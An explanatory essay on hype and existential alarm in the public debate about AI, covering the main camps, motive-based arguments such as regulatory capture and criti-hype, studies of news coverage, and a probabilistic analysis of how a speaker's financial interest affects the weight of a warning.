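# Hype and existential alarm in the public debate about AI, and the motives each side sees in the other

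## Who is arguing, and about what

The public debate about artificial intelligence (AI) is about how capable AI systems will become, how soon, and whether they will leave people better or worse off. Executives, investors, researchers, journalists and politicians all take part. Some promise cures for most diseases and much greater wealth, and some warn that AI could kill everyone. Others think both the promises and the warnings are exaggerated, or object that AI is already doing damage that gets too little attention. Much of the argument is about motives, and participants often explain an opponent's claims by what the opponent stands to gain from them.

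On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed legislation that would let the US government block the training or release of AI models. Within hours, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, asked for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans. They warned that something far beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control", even if its makers had given it the right aims. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", a term for an industry turning the rules or the regulator to its own advantage. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote his reasoning that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, while the rules would not work for the many small custom models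 that businesses use. His argument is about who would bear the costs and doesn't address whether Altman and Brockman are right about control.

### Hype, alarm and two separate questions

Hype means making or repeating claims that overstate what a technology does or will soon do, in ways that raise attention, investment or sales. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines it more strictly, as any claim about AI performance or capability that lacks proper empirical or theoretical support. The two definitions classify forecasts differently. Nobody can run an experiment on the AI of 2030, so under the stricter definition nearly every prediction about it is hype, including the fearful ones, and a prediction could be hype and still come true. Overstatement seems the better test for a debate made up so largely of forecasts, although often nobody can tell whether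 a forecast was hype until its date has passed.

People can hype AI without lying. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, examine words such as "reasoning" and "hallucination", which have a narrow technical sense in AI research and a much richer everyday one. An audience hears the everyday sense and pictures something like a human mind, while a researcher who is challenged can fall back on the technical sense. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting" and argue that it can mislead even when the speaker is sincere, because institutions reward the ambiguity. Tech Policy Press' *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy* describes a cruder pressure on startup founders, whom incubators train, and many investors urge, to exaggerate the size of their market and the readiness of their product. On this account, the typical person who hypes a product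 is indifferent to truth.

Existential alarm means public warnings that advanced AI could kill all or most people or permanently end human control. It does not include warnings about job losses or fraud. In this debate, a skeptic doubts that AI is, or soon will be, as powerful as both its promoters and those who fear extinction say.

These positions answer two questions that are easily confused. The power question is how capable AI will soon be, and the outcome question is whether the result will be good or bad. A confident answer to the power question does not settle the outcome question. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), for example, Amodei describes AI as capable of both great good and great ill, but rejects the idea that it is a dice roll with a fixed chance of disaster. In his view, the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it.

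AI can do harm even if its abilities are limited. Sharma's *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) uses the term "Impossible AI" for systems that supposedly do things no system could do, such as detecting criminality in a face. Police forces and employers can do harm with such products because the products do not work.

### Five groups

The two questions are enough to place most of the people who appear in the debate.

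| Group | How powerful will AI soon be? | Will the result be good or bad? |
|---|---|---|
| Promoters who oppose restraint | Very powerful | Good, if governments stay out of the way |
| Insiders who build AI and warn of it | Very powerful | Either, depending on how people build and govern it |
| Outsiders who warn of it | Very powerful, or likely enough to be so that people should prepare | Possibly catastrophic, especially if nobody slows down |
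| Skeptics | Much less powerful than the groups above believe | No common answer |
| Present-harm critics | Often doubtful, though their case does not depend on it | Bad already, in ways that need attention first |

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, promotes AI and opposes restraint. In 2023 he wrote an essay titled "Why AI Will Save the World". In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups and tied their fate to American technological supremacy.

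Amodei is the obvious representative of the insiders, the current or former employees and executives of companies that build the most capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also listed loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the dangers, and concluded that developers must slow down. Amodei does not accept the label "doomer", and in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he criticized people who think doom is inevitable or treat AI risk in a quasi-religious way. Other insiders have since endorsed slower development too. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI labs did so within nine hours of one another that September.

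Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, warns from outside the AI companies. In *AI #195* (2026), he wrote that superintelligent AI researchers, or even AIs capable of overthrowing governments, might arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down, then added, "We also might not." Because he is warning about a possibility, a skeptic can't rebut him by showing that the event is uncertain. Many of the ideas behind such warnings go back to LessWrong, a web forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* recommends treating this community with the same caution as any other that has spent years on a single subject, but grants that this history does not make its members wrong.

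Dave Karpf, one of the skeptics, often dissects the manifestos of technology executives. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) responded to another insider's warning by granting that people in the labs sincerely believe superintelligence is near and might end humanity, but added that their belief is no reason for anyone else to share it. A skeptic of this kind can still want strict rules. A week later, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely, but objected to the idea that the industry should police itself.

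Present-harm critics hold that the harms AI is already causing deserve attention before speculative future ones. Nicholas Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, describes AI's problems as widespread and multiplying, and adds that none involves "a digital demon that kills us all". Many such critics are also skeptics, but someone could think extinction a real possibility and still put discrimination, surveillance or fraud first because those already have victims.

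People do not always stay in one group. Elon Musk has been among the most prominent people to warn of an AI apocalypse. He also runs SpaceX, which rebranded itself as an AI company in 2026. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that SpaceX predicted it might eventually make $26.5 trillion from AI sales.

### What promoters and the alarmed have in common

Promoters of AI and people alarmed by it often disagree about whether it will turn out well, but they agree that it will be very powerful. An AI that could cure most major diseases within a decade would have to be extraordinarily good at research, planning and working without supervision, and much the same abilities would make it hard to control. Amodei writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power", a phrase that could serve equally well as a promise or a warning. Skeptics reject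 the premise that AI will be this powerful, and if they are right, both the largest promises and the largest fears lose their support.

Evidence that AI is improving rapidly counts against the skeptics, but it doesn't show whether the promoters or the alarmed are closer to the truth. Deciding between those two requires different evidence, such as evidence about whether developers can predict and correct what their systems do.

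Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the term "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, "You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype" (cited in Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*). *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) describes it as criticism that both needs hype and feeds on it. The critic accepts a company's inflated account of its product, turns the promise into a threat, and so helps to spread the account. In Vinsel's own example, which Horning retells in *The postman always rings twice*, critics who said that targeted advertisements on social media controlled users' minds were repeating the industry's dubious claims about how well its advertisements worked.

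Sharma gives the example of Jeff Merkley, a US senator who worried that emotion-recognition systems could help governments spot dissidents in public places with great accuracy. That worry assumes the systems can read emotions, as their makers claim. Sharma disputes that claim, citing research that people do not express emotions uniformly. A legislator who acted on Merkley's worry might ban the technology at protests and do nothing about its use in hiring. The ban could even help the makers, since it would imply that their product works.

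Writers have since applied the term to fears of a rogue artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human mental abilities, but the fit is less clear there. In the emotion-recognition case, the charge of criti-hype rests on researchers' independent evidence that the makers' claims were false. Calling a warning about superintelligence criti-hype assumes a low answer to the power question, which is what the skeptic and the person giving the warning disagree about. Vinsel has a general reason for leaning that way. In 2023, in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*, he wrote that early narratives about new technologies are almost always wrong, and that overestimating new systems is central to investment bubbles. This is a fair reason to start out doubtful, though how long to stay doubtful depends on what the systems turn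 out to do.

### Why motives matter so much here

Few listeners can judge a technical claim about AI, and the vocabulary that LaCroix and colleagues describe makes it harder for them to know what the claim is. Much of the best evidence is also unavailable to them. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei names AI companies as a source of risk and acknowledges that they have the greatest expertise on how to use their models. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. Hardly anyone outside the companies can examine those models to see whether the employees are right.

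Outsiders can sometimes check an AI system's result but not the system itself. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased versions of its Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Experts could point out that the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power, and cryptographers took it seriously enough to form an emergency review group. But outsiders had to rely on Anthropic to learn what else the models could do. People who have to rely on someone's word in this way tend to ask who is speaking and what they want.

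That question has some force because so much money is involved, as Anthropic's first sale of shares to the public shows. On November 19, 2026, the company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, beating the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June, CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported. Trading opened at $111.50 a share, and shortly before noon the company was worth $2.01 trillion. By the close, the price was $97.17 and the company was worth about $1.75 trillion, some $260 billion less than before noon.

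Generative AI, which produces text and images, received $2.3 billion in total funding in 2023, according to the MIT Sloan Management Review article. Anthropic alone raised about 35 times as much in a single sale. Landymore writes that some estimates put current spending on AI infrastructure as high as $800 billion a year.

Prices on this scale depend heavily on what investors believe about the power question. Karpf noted that Anthropic, while preparing to go public, was boasting of a "total addressable market" of $30 trillion, meaning the revenue it would earn if it won every possible customer. That figure makes sense only if AI comes to do a very large share of the world's work. Anyone who owns shares in an AI company therefore has a financial interest in how other people answer the power question. Shareholders often have an interest in how people answer the outcome question too, because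 fear of AI can lead to laws that restrict it.

A motive argument discounts a claim by pointing to what the speaker gains if people believe it. People who argue this way usually suggest that the speaker would make the claim even if it were false. Karpf's remark about sincere insiders illustrates one limit of such arguments. A speaker who is not thinking of gain can still be mistaken, so clearing someone of a bad motive does not show that the claim is true.

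Several arguments about motive recur in the debate, and Amodei names some of them when he complains that Anthropic's warnings and its support for regulation get it "accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". The advertising charge is that companies warn of catastrophe to make their products look powerful and valuable. The capture charge, which Sacks brought against Amodei, is that the warnings are meant to obtain regulation that protects large AI companies from competitors. The distraction charge is that talk of extinction draws attention and regulation away from harms AI does now. New Lines Magazine attributed a charge of attention-seeking to "a cynic", who would say that Musk's talk of Armageddon kept his name in the press and improved his image as a futurist, though the magazine allowed that he might believe it. Those who warn about AI argue in turn that reassurance protects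 investments. An investor such as Andreessen, whose firm backs startups that new rules might burden, has a financial reason to call the danger small whether or not it is.

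## Whether hype and alarm really alternate

People who argue about motives in the AI debate often also claim that the debate moves in cycles, with grand promises giving way to fear or disappointment and then returning. Both sides find this claim useful because it lets them dismiss whatever their opponents are saying now as the latest phase of the cycle. Anyone can check this claim against the dates of the main events and counts of news articles.

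### The main events in order

- In 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and other American computer scientists introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a proposal to raise research funds, according to Rehak's *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2025). By 1972 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was complaining of daily reports that computers would soon take over people's jobs.
- In 1973, the British government cut its funding for AI research after the mathematician James Lighthill reported that the field had not delivered what it had promised.
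- In 1987, the market for specialized AI computers collapsed, and the field entered the best known of its "AI winters", periods when money and interest dry up.
- In October 2014, Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat". That December the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that it could end the human race.
- On March 22, 2023, less than four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a nonprofit called the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. It asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's newest model, GPT-4, for at least six months.
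- On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it.
- In February 2025, governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, where the US vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. The first meeting in the series, in England in 2023, had been the AI Safety Summit.
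- In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people who had expected a bigger advance. Sam Altman said that month that investors were overexcited about AI, and talk of a bubble spread.
- In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from general release, and in July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government for a way to slow AI down, as Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026).
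- On September 12, 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development. Berkowitz described their new position as safety over growth, "even at a cost".
- In the first week of November 2026, share prices fell after the Democrats swept the US midterm elections, a result that raised fears of an AI slowdown, according to Burton's *AI bubble fears* (2026). AI stocks fell sharply again two weeks later, NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) reported, in the same week as Anthropic's record sale of shares.
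- On November 30, 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, Dario Amodei, Altman and Greg Brockman published their proposals for limits. Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day, according to VandeHei and Allen.

This list contains only events that drew a lot of attention, and picking the most prominent event of each year would make almost any subject appear to swing between extremes. Some entries also combine hope and fear. The pause letter appeared eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and the letter worried people largely because GPT-4 was so impressive. In November 2026, investors paid a record sum for Anthropic's shares and sold off other AI stocks in the same week. Eleven days later, Anthropic's chief executive asked the government for power to block AI models.

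The list also mixes two kinds of bad news. Funders withdrew in 1973 and 1987 because AI had turned out weaker than its promoters had promised, whereas Musk, Hawking and the signers of the 2023 statement worried that AI would become too powerful. These are opposite views of AI's power, so a pendulum with promises at one end cannot have both disappointment and alarm at the other. The bubble fears of November 2026 are hard to classify too, because an investor who sells because politicians may slow AI down need not think that AI is weak.

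Governments' agendas come closest to a real swing between alarm and hype, as the change from a "safety" summit to an "action" summit suggests. A summit has one title and a short program, so a new priority tends to push out an old one. The press has much more room and can print a hopeful story and a frightening one on the same day.

### What researchers have counted

If hope and fear took turns in the news, hopeful coverage should shrink when fearful coverage grows, and the reverse. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) provides a thirty-year record that bears on this. Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million *New York Times* articles, published between January 1986 and mid-2016, for paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, and found just over 8,000. Three paid workers rated each paragraph's attitude to the future of AI on a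 five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic. They also marked whether it contained any of a set of specific hopes and concerns, such as better healthcare or loss of human control.

Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the thirty years. Both kinds became much more common after 2009, as did coverage of AI in general. During the AI winter that followed the 1987 collapse, the *Times* wrote less and less about AI rather than becoming more fearful of it, and coverage reached its lowest point in 1995. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988.

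The mix of hopes and fears did change, but the change was lasting. By the end of the period, the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control was more than three times what it had been in the 1980s, and hopes for healthcare had grown too. Work is the one subject where fear seems to have replaced hope. Hopes that AI would improve work became less common in the articles while fears that it would destroy jobs increased, with no sign of a reversal in the thirty years.

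The detailed findings call for some caution. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of loss of control in the entire period, and they counted a hope or concern as present if just one of three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on one concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express it. They did find a similar rise in talk of losing control in Reddit posts between 2010 and 2015. But yearly totals could hide a swing that lasted only a few weeks.

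Other studies of the years before ChatGPT differ on the tone of coverage. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) summarizes two of them. Garvey and Maskal looked at six decades of news up to 2018 and found most of it positive, while Nguyen and Hekman found an increasingly critical tone in the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. Both could be right, since coverage can be mostly positive and still become more critical. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) interprets Garvey and Maskal's results in roughly this way, saying that journalists kept promoting technological progress while writing more about inequality, surveillance and bias.

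ChatGPT's launch is the best test of how a sudden shock affects coverage. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before the launch and the six months after. Software labelled each sentence about AI with the kinds of situation it described, such as a warning or a risk. The average number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842, and the share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

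Multiplying those figures gives an increase from about 50 to about 377 articles a month with some language of danger, and from about 82 to about 465 without any. The first group grew faster, but the second still became more than five times as large. This is only a rough test, because an article without the language of danger isn't necessarily hopeful. The researchers searched through Google, which may favor recent articles, so the growth in the total could be somewhat exaggerated.

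For the study, two people also read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from before the launch and half from after. One reader judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other did so in 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase concerned fraud and other abuses of particular tools. The share about broad or unspecified threats roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count. The sample ended on May 31, 2023, one day after the extinction statement, so that statement can explain almost none of the change.

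In *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*, Pedersen (2024) looked at individual articles from the same months. She collected 91 articles mentioning ChatGPT from the *Globe and Mail*, a Canadian newspaper, and *The Economist*, and examined the 55 that touched on education. Claims about the overwhelming scope of AI's abilities appeared in 27 of them, and vulnerability, fear or existential risk in 19. With job loss and human-like descriptions of AI, the counts add up to 70, so some articles must have contained more than one theme. Pedersen concludes that AI hype consists of awe and dread at the same time. Because she defines the term that way from the start, her counts are better evidence than her conclusion.

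The tone of AI coverage varies by region as well as over time. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) examined 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. It used two AI models to state the moral of each story and rate its tone. North American stories were more likely to have a moral of caution and less likely to have one of innovation or collaboration. A North American article about AI had an estimated 33.1% chance of being negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions. North American coverage of other subjects was also more negative than coverage elsewhere. In a comparison group of North American articles on those subjects, the estimated chance was 40.8%.

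When Piper and Pearman compared articles with the same tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. They take this to mean that North American caution about AI largely reflects a general habit of negative news. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a reporter who is worried about AI will write a more negative article, so adjusting for tone removes some of the concern it is supposed to measure. The comparison with other subjects is more convincing, since American and Canadian stories about AI are slightly less gloomy than those about other subjects.

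*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) uses the largest collection of texts, with 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter accounts from January 2018 to April 2023. The researchers used software to group words that occur in similar contexts into topics, which then guided their interviews with 44 AI professionals. They conducted 57 interviews, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. The study aimed to map how people frame AI and does not test whether some frames replace others over time.

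Its interviews are still informative, because they took place before and after ChatGPT's launch. Anthis and colleagues identified whether to slow AI down or speed it up as one of the main disputes, and they found people on both sides. Those who discussed moral questions tended to stress either benefits or dangers. But in 2023 a data scientist whom the researchers call Diana said of a chatbot, "I love it, but it scares me at the same time."

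Together, these counts do not support the idea that hype and alarm alternate. Hope and fear about AI mostly grow together when AI attracts attention. Attention shifts among particular hopes and fears, and since ChatGPT the balance has moved somewhat toward fear. But none of these studies covers news published after September 2024, so the evidence for the apparent swings of 2025 and 2026 is a list of events, with all the problems of such a list.

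### How the news produces both

A wave of coverage usually starts with a specific event, such as a product launch, an accident or an open letter. After ChatGPT's launch, 15 of the 18 sites that Ryazanov and colleagues studied mentioned it by name in between half and three quarters of their AI articles. Such a launch gives hopeful and worried writers the same new fact. A chatbot that can write a fluent essay can save an office worker an afternoon, and it can also help a student cheat or a swindler write better emails.

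Reporters then need someone to explain the event, often within hours, and the company responsible has the information and a press office. J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen documented the result in a 2018 study of British news about AI. Nearly 60% of the articles were about an industry product, announcement or initiative, and about a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

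A small group of people also shapes the coverage. Ryazanov and colleagues summarize a later study of thirty years of American and British media, in which Brennen's team found that ten AI experts received 70% of the space given to such experts. Nguyen and Hekman found that one journalist, Cade Metz, had written more than 200 of the 3,098 articles in their sample. Ryazanov's team found that news about AI contained relatively more quoted statements and more references to executives and political leaders after ChatGPT's launch. Some of the extra statements were the chatbot's own output, so the growth in human sources was probably smaller than the raw figure.

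In 2018, reliance on company sources could be expected to make coverage more favorable, but executives now supply many of the warnings too. The events of September 12 and November 30, 2026 were both announcements by AI companies, and a reporter who relied entirely on those companies would have written an alarming story each time. This reliance does explain why so much of the coverage assumes that AI is very powerful, since most people who run AI companies believe that, whether they are promising cures or asking for limits.

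Editors also prefer conflict and extreme claims. On September 13, 2026, Berkowitz described the four labs' agreement as the product of "nine startling hours". Three days later, Gonzalez (2026), in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*, and ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (2026) reported a split in the industry. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* added that nobody seemed willing to slow down. All of these reports could be accurate, but a reader who saw only the headlines might think that opinion had changed within a week, when reporters had moved on to people who had disagreed all along.

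The last step is the reply. People may respond to a bold promise by asking what such a powerful system could do in the wrong hands, and to a warning by asking what the person giving it wants. The reply can come very quickly. VandeHei and Allen published their column about the November 30 proposals early on December 2. About an hour later, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) reprinted its opening lines and suggested that the companies might just want rules that would protect them from new competitors. After a disappointing product, skeptics can say that the warnings were exaggerated too, until the next impressive product lets the people who gave the warnings say they were right.

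Warnings can even produce hype. Anthis and colleagues describe how someone might argue that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate the industry. As the message spreads, people drop the second claim, and investors hear only the first. The best-known case is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that advanced AI could kill everyone. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

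The evidence for this account is uneven. Researchers have measured the surge in coverage after a launch, the reliance on company sources and the negativity of North American news. Nobody has shown in comparable detail that one wave of coverage causes the next, and Anthis and colleagues present their mechanism as plausible rather than proven. Still, the account can explain why the debate seems to alternate even though the counts show that it doesn't, because the newest reply gets the headline while the people it answers keep making their case.

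### Hype cycles, deep hype and moral panic

The best-known theory of technological excitement is the consulting firm Gartner's "hype cycle", in which expectations for a new technology rise too high, fall into disillusionment, and then settle at a realistic level. The history of AI up to 1987 fits the first two stages fairly well. But Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that scholars have called the model a folk theory and criticized it as inaccurate and simplistic. The model also doesn't account for existential alarm, because disillusioned people think a technology does too little, while people who fear extinction worry that it will do too much.

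Sociologists who study expectations treat a promise about a future technology as something that changes behavior now. When a company announces what its technology will do, investors and rivals act quickly because they are afraid of missing the opportunity. Their money and effort then make the promise look more credible, which draws in others. Technologies with vague or general uses recover from disappointment more easily than a drug with one use, because their promoters can attach the same excitement to a new purpose. This helps explain how AI survived two funding collapses.

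The same account can cover fears, because a frightening forecast also moves money and people, as Yudkowsky's apparently did. But it gives no way to tell good forecasts from bad ones. Investors rush toward technologies that will work and ones that won't for much the same reasons, so a rush is weak evidence that a technology will work.

Belsunces Gonçalves proposes the idea of "deep hype" to explain why excitement about artificial general intelligence (AGI) has lasted so long. Ordinary hype is about something expected soon, and it fades when that thing fails to arrive. Deep hype is about a promised transformation of civilization at some indefinite time. It rests on many uncertainties, including what AGI is, when it will come, what people will use it for and whether it will threaten human survival. Nobody can currently show that such a promise is false, so attention and investment continue.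 SpaceX's prediction of what it might eventually earn from AI sales is a good example.

The idea works less well for claims with dates. People will be able to judge Amodei's forecast about curing diseases by the mid-2030s. It works even less well for results that outsiders can check now, such as the attack on new encryption standards that Anthropic disclosed. A promise that is hard to test also isn't necessarily inflated, since a true forecast about the distant future would be just as hard to confirm today. And if deep hype protects the industry from disappointment, the bubble fears of 2025 and 2026 need some other explanation.

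Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that much public hostility to AI resembles a moral panic. They use the sociologist Stanley Cohen's model, in which a fairly minor incident attracts exaggerated coverage and public figures condemn some group as a threat to society's values. Experts offer diagnoses, and the authorities respond with new laws or surveillance that outlast the panic. They recognize that AI departs from this model in two ways. The loudest warnings come from the executives, scientists and investors of the leading AI companies, rather than from the outside moralists Cohen would expect. And the target is an imagined, all-powerful version of a commercial product instead of a marginalized group.

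These large departures leave little of Cohen's model beyond the exaggerated coverage. The term also assumes that the public reaction is out of proportion to the harm. Luccioni and LaCroix have some evidence of that for AI companions, citing findings that early fears of social isolation were often exaggerated. Calling warnings of extinction a panic, like calling them criti-hype, assumes that the skeptics are right.

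Some of the hostility is a response to concrete problems rather than a panic. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves describe data centers that strain local supplies of electricity and water, and temporary bans on building them in places as different as New York State and Thailand. A resident who objects to a nearby data center may have no opinion about superintelligence.

The dates also make it harder to believe that AI companies are behind the alarm. The *New York Times* reported in 2009 that computer scientists were debating limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control. Fast and Horvitz found that the share of AI coverage expressing such fears had more than tripled by the middle of 2016, when OpenAI was about six months old and Anthropic did not yet exist. Company executives did not start the alarm, though they may have made it much louder since then.

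## When a speaker's interest is evidence about the claim

AI companies did not start the alarm about losing control of AI, but they may profit from repeating it, and other people may profit from dismissing it. How a listener should interpret this depends on three separate questions: whether the speaker is sincere, whether they benefit, and whether the claim is true.

Whether a speaker benefits from a claim, whether they believe it, and whether it is true are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible. An executive may honestly believe that AI is dangerous, gain from saying so, and be mistaken. A lobbyist may call AI safe only because they are paid to, and be right. The questions also call for different evidence. Share registers and funding records show who benefits. What people said in private, or did before there was money in it, can show whether they mean what they say.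 Neither kind of evidence shows whether developers could control a system far more capable than they are.

An AI company gains when people find its product frighteningly powerful, but that does not show that its executives' warnings are insincere, because people often come to believe claims they profit from. An insincere warning can also be true. The common argument that infers insincerity from the gain, and then infers from the insincerity that there is no danger, is therefore weak at both steps. A sincere speaker whose fortune depends on AI becoming powerful may still find the evidence of its power more convincing than an outsider would.

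### The genetic fallacy and the circumstantial ad hominem

Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for judging a belief or practice merely by its origin. The Blog of the APA's *why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021) gives the example of smoking bans. When Western countries considered them, the tobacco industry pointed out that Nazi Germany had introduced such bans first. That was no reason to reject the bans, because the overwhelming evidence that smoking is harmful does not depend on the Nazis.

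An ad hominem argument tries to discredit what a person says by bringing up something bad about the person or their situation. In the circumstantial version, the complaint is usually that the person has an interest in the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes factory owners whose studies find that their pollution is within legal limits. People may reject the studies as self-serving, even though they could be sound. Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* reports a definition that also covers allegations of dogmatic bias. By that definition, dismissing people who fear AI by calling them a quasi-religious movement is also a circumstantial ad hominem.

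Introductory logic books usually treat ad hominem arguments as mistakes. According to Scientific American, the philosopher Douglas Walton, who studied them closely, considers them valid when the facts about the person are relevant to the conclusion. Anthropic's financial interest is relevant when the company describes what an unreleased model can do and offers only its word. It matters much less for the company's disclosure of an attack on new encryption standards, because cryptographers could examine the attack themselves.

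Walton was stricter about using someone's situation to exclude them from a discussion. *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (Krabbe and Walton, 1993) examines attacks claiming that an opponent's circumstances make it inappropriate for them to hold a view or make a criticism. *Poisoning the Well* (Walton, 2006) analyzes a related tactic as an improper way to silence an opponent on an issue both sides had agreed to discuss. Barring everyone with a financial stake from discussing AI's dangers would exclude most of the people who have worked on the most capable models. Listeners can let these people speak without taking their word for what they say.

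The origin of a belief matters because some ways of forming beliefs are more reliable than others. The forum post *The Genetic Fallacy* uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. People who cannot work out the best move themselves can still trust the computer's choice if they understand how its program searches for moves. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) gives the general form of the argument, which is that a belief is probably true if it came from a process that is usually right.

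It is much harder to argue from a bad origin to the conclusion that a belief is false. Klement's example of an unreliable process is asking a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives haphazard answers to yes-or-no questions. A belief that came from the toy has no support, but the toy still gives the right answer half the time. A belief's origin would be evidence that it is false only if the process that produced it were wrong much more often than right, and Klement thinks such processes are rare. He applies the same reasoning to a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that she could not win otherwise. Her motive does not make the position wrong, just as her courage would not make it right if the position had cost her campaign contributions instead.

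Klement also examines a form of argument that is common in the AI debate, although his examples come from elsewhere. The argument is that a belief is probably true because the best explanation for why certain people hold it is that they have found good evidence. Anyone who says that AI must be dangerous because its own builders are afraid of it argues this way. A motive argument is a fair reply, since it offers another explanation for what the builders say. If the reply succeeds, their fear no longer supports the claim, but arguments that do not rely on their word are unaffected.

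Palomar College's *Ad Hominem* distinguishes arguments from decisions. Judges have to step aside from cases in which they have a personal interest because it could affect their decision. With an argument, the listener decides whether to accept it and can examine it directly. Listeners who aren't able to do that have more reason to ask about the speaker's interests.

### How much weight a motive removes

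Probability theory gives a rule for how far a warning should change a listener's mind. The listener starts with prior odds, meaning the probability that there is danger divided by the probability that there is none. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the speaker would give the warning if there were danger, divided by the probability that the speaker would give it anyway. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which are the odds after the listener has heard the warning:

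posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a listener thinks there is a 10% chance of danger, or odds of 1 to 9. A disinterested expert would warn with probability 0.6 if there were danger and 0.1 if not. A warning from this expert has a likelihood ratio of 6, so it raises the odds to 6 to 9 and the probability to 40%. An expert who gains from warning would do so with probability 0.9 if there were danger and 0.6 if not. That warning has a ratio of only 1.5 and raises the probability to about 14%. A warning from an expert who would warn regardless has a ratio of 1 and leaves the probability at 10%.

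| Speaker | Probability of warning if there is danger | Probability of warning if there is none | Estimate of danger after a warning | Estimate of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 0.6 | 0.1 | 40% | about 5% |
| Gains from warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | about 14% | about 3% |
| Warns regardless | 1 | 1 | 10% | (never silent) |

The expert's interest removes most of the warning's value as evidence of danger, but it does not make the warning evidence of safety. The warning would be evidence of safety only if the expert were more likely to give it when there was no danger than when there was. A company could behave this way, for instance by talking about imaginary dangers while hiding real ones, but showing that it does would take more evidence than the fact that it profits from fear.

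When an expert gains from giving warnings, their silence is more informative than a warning. An expert who stays silent despite that incentive has probably seen little to warn about, so the listener's estimate should fall to about 3%.

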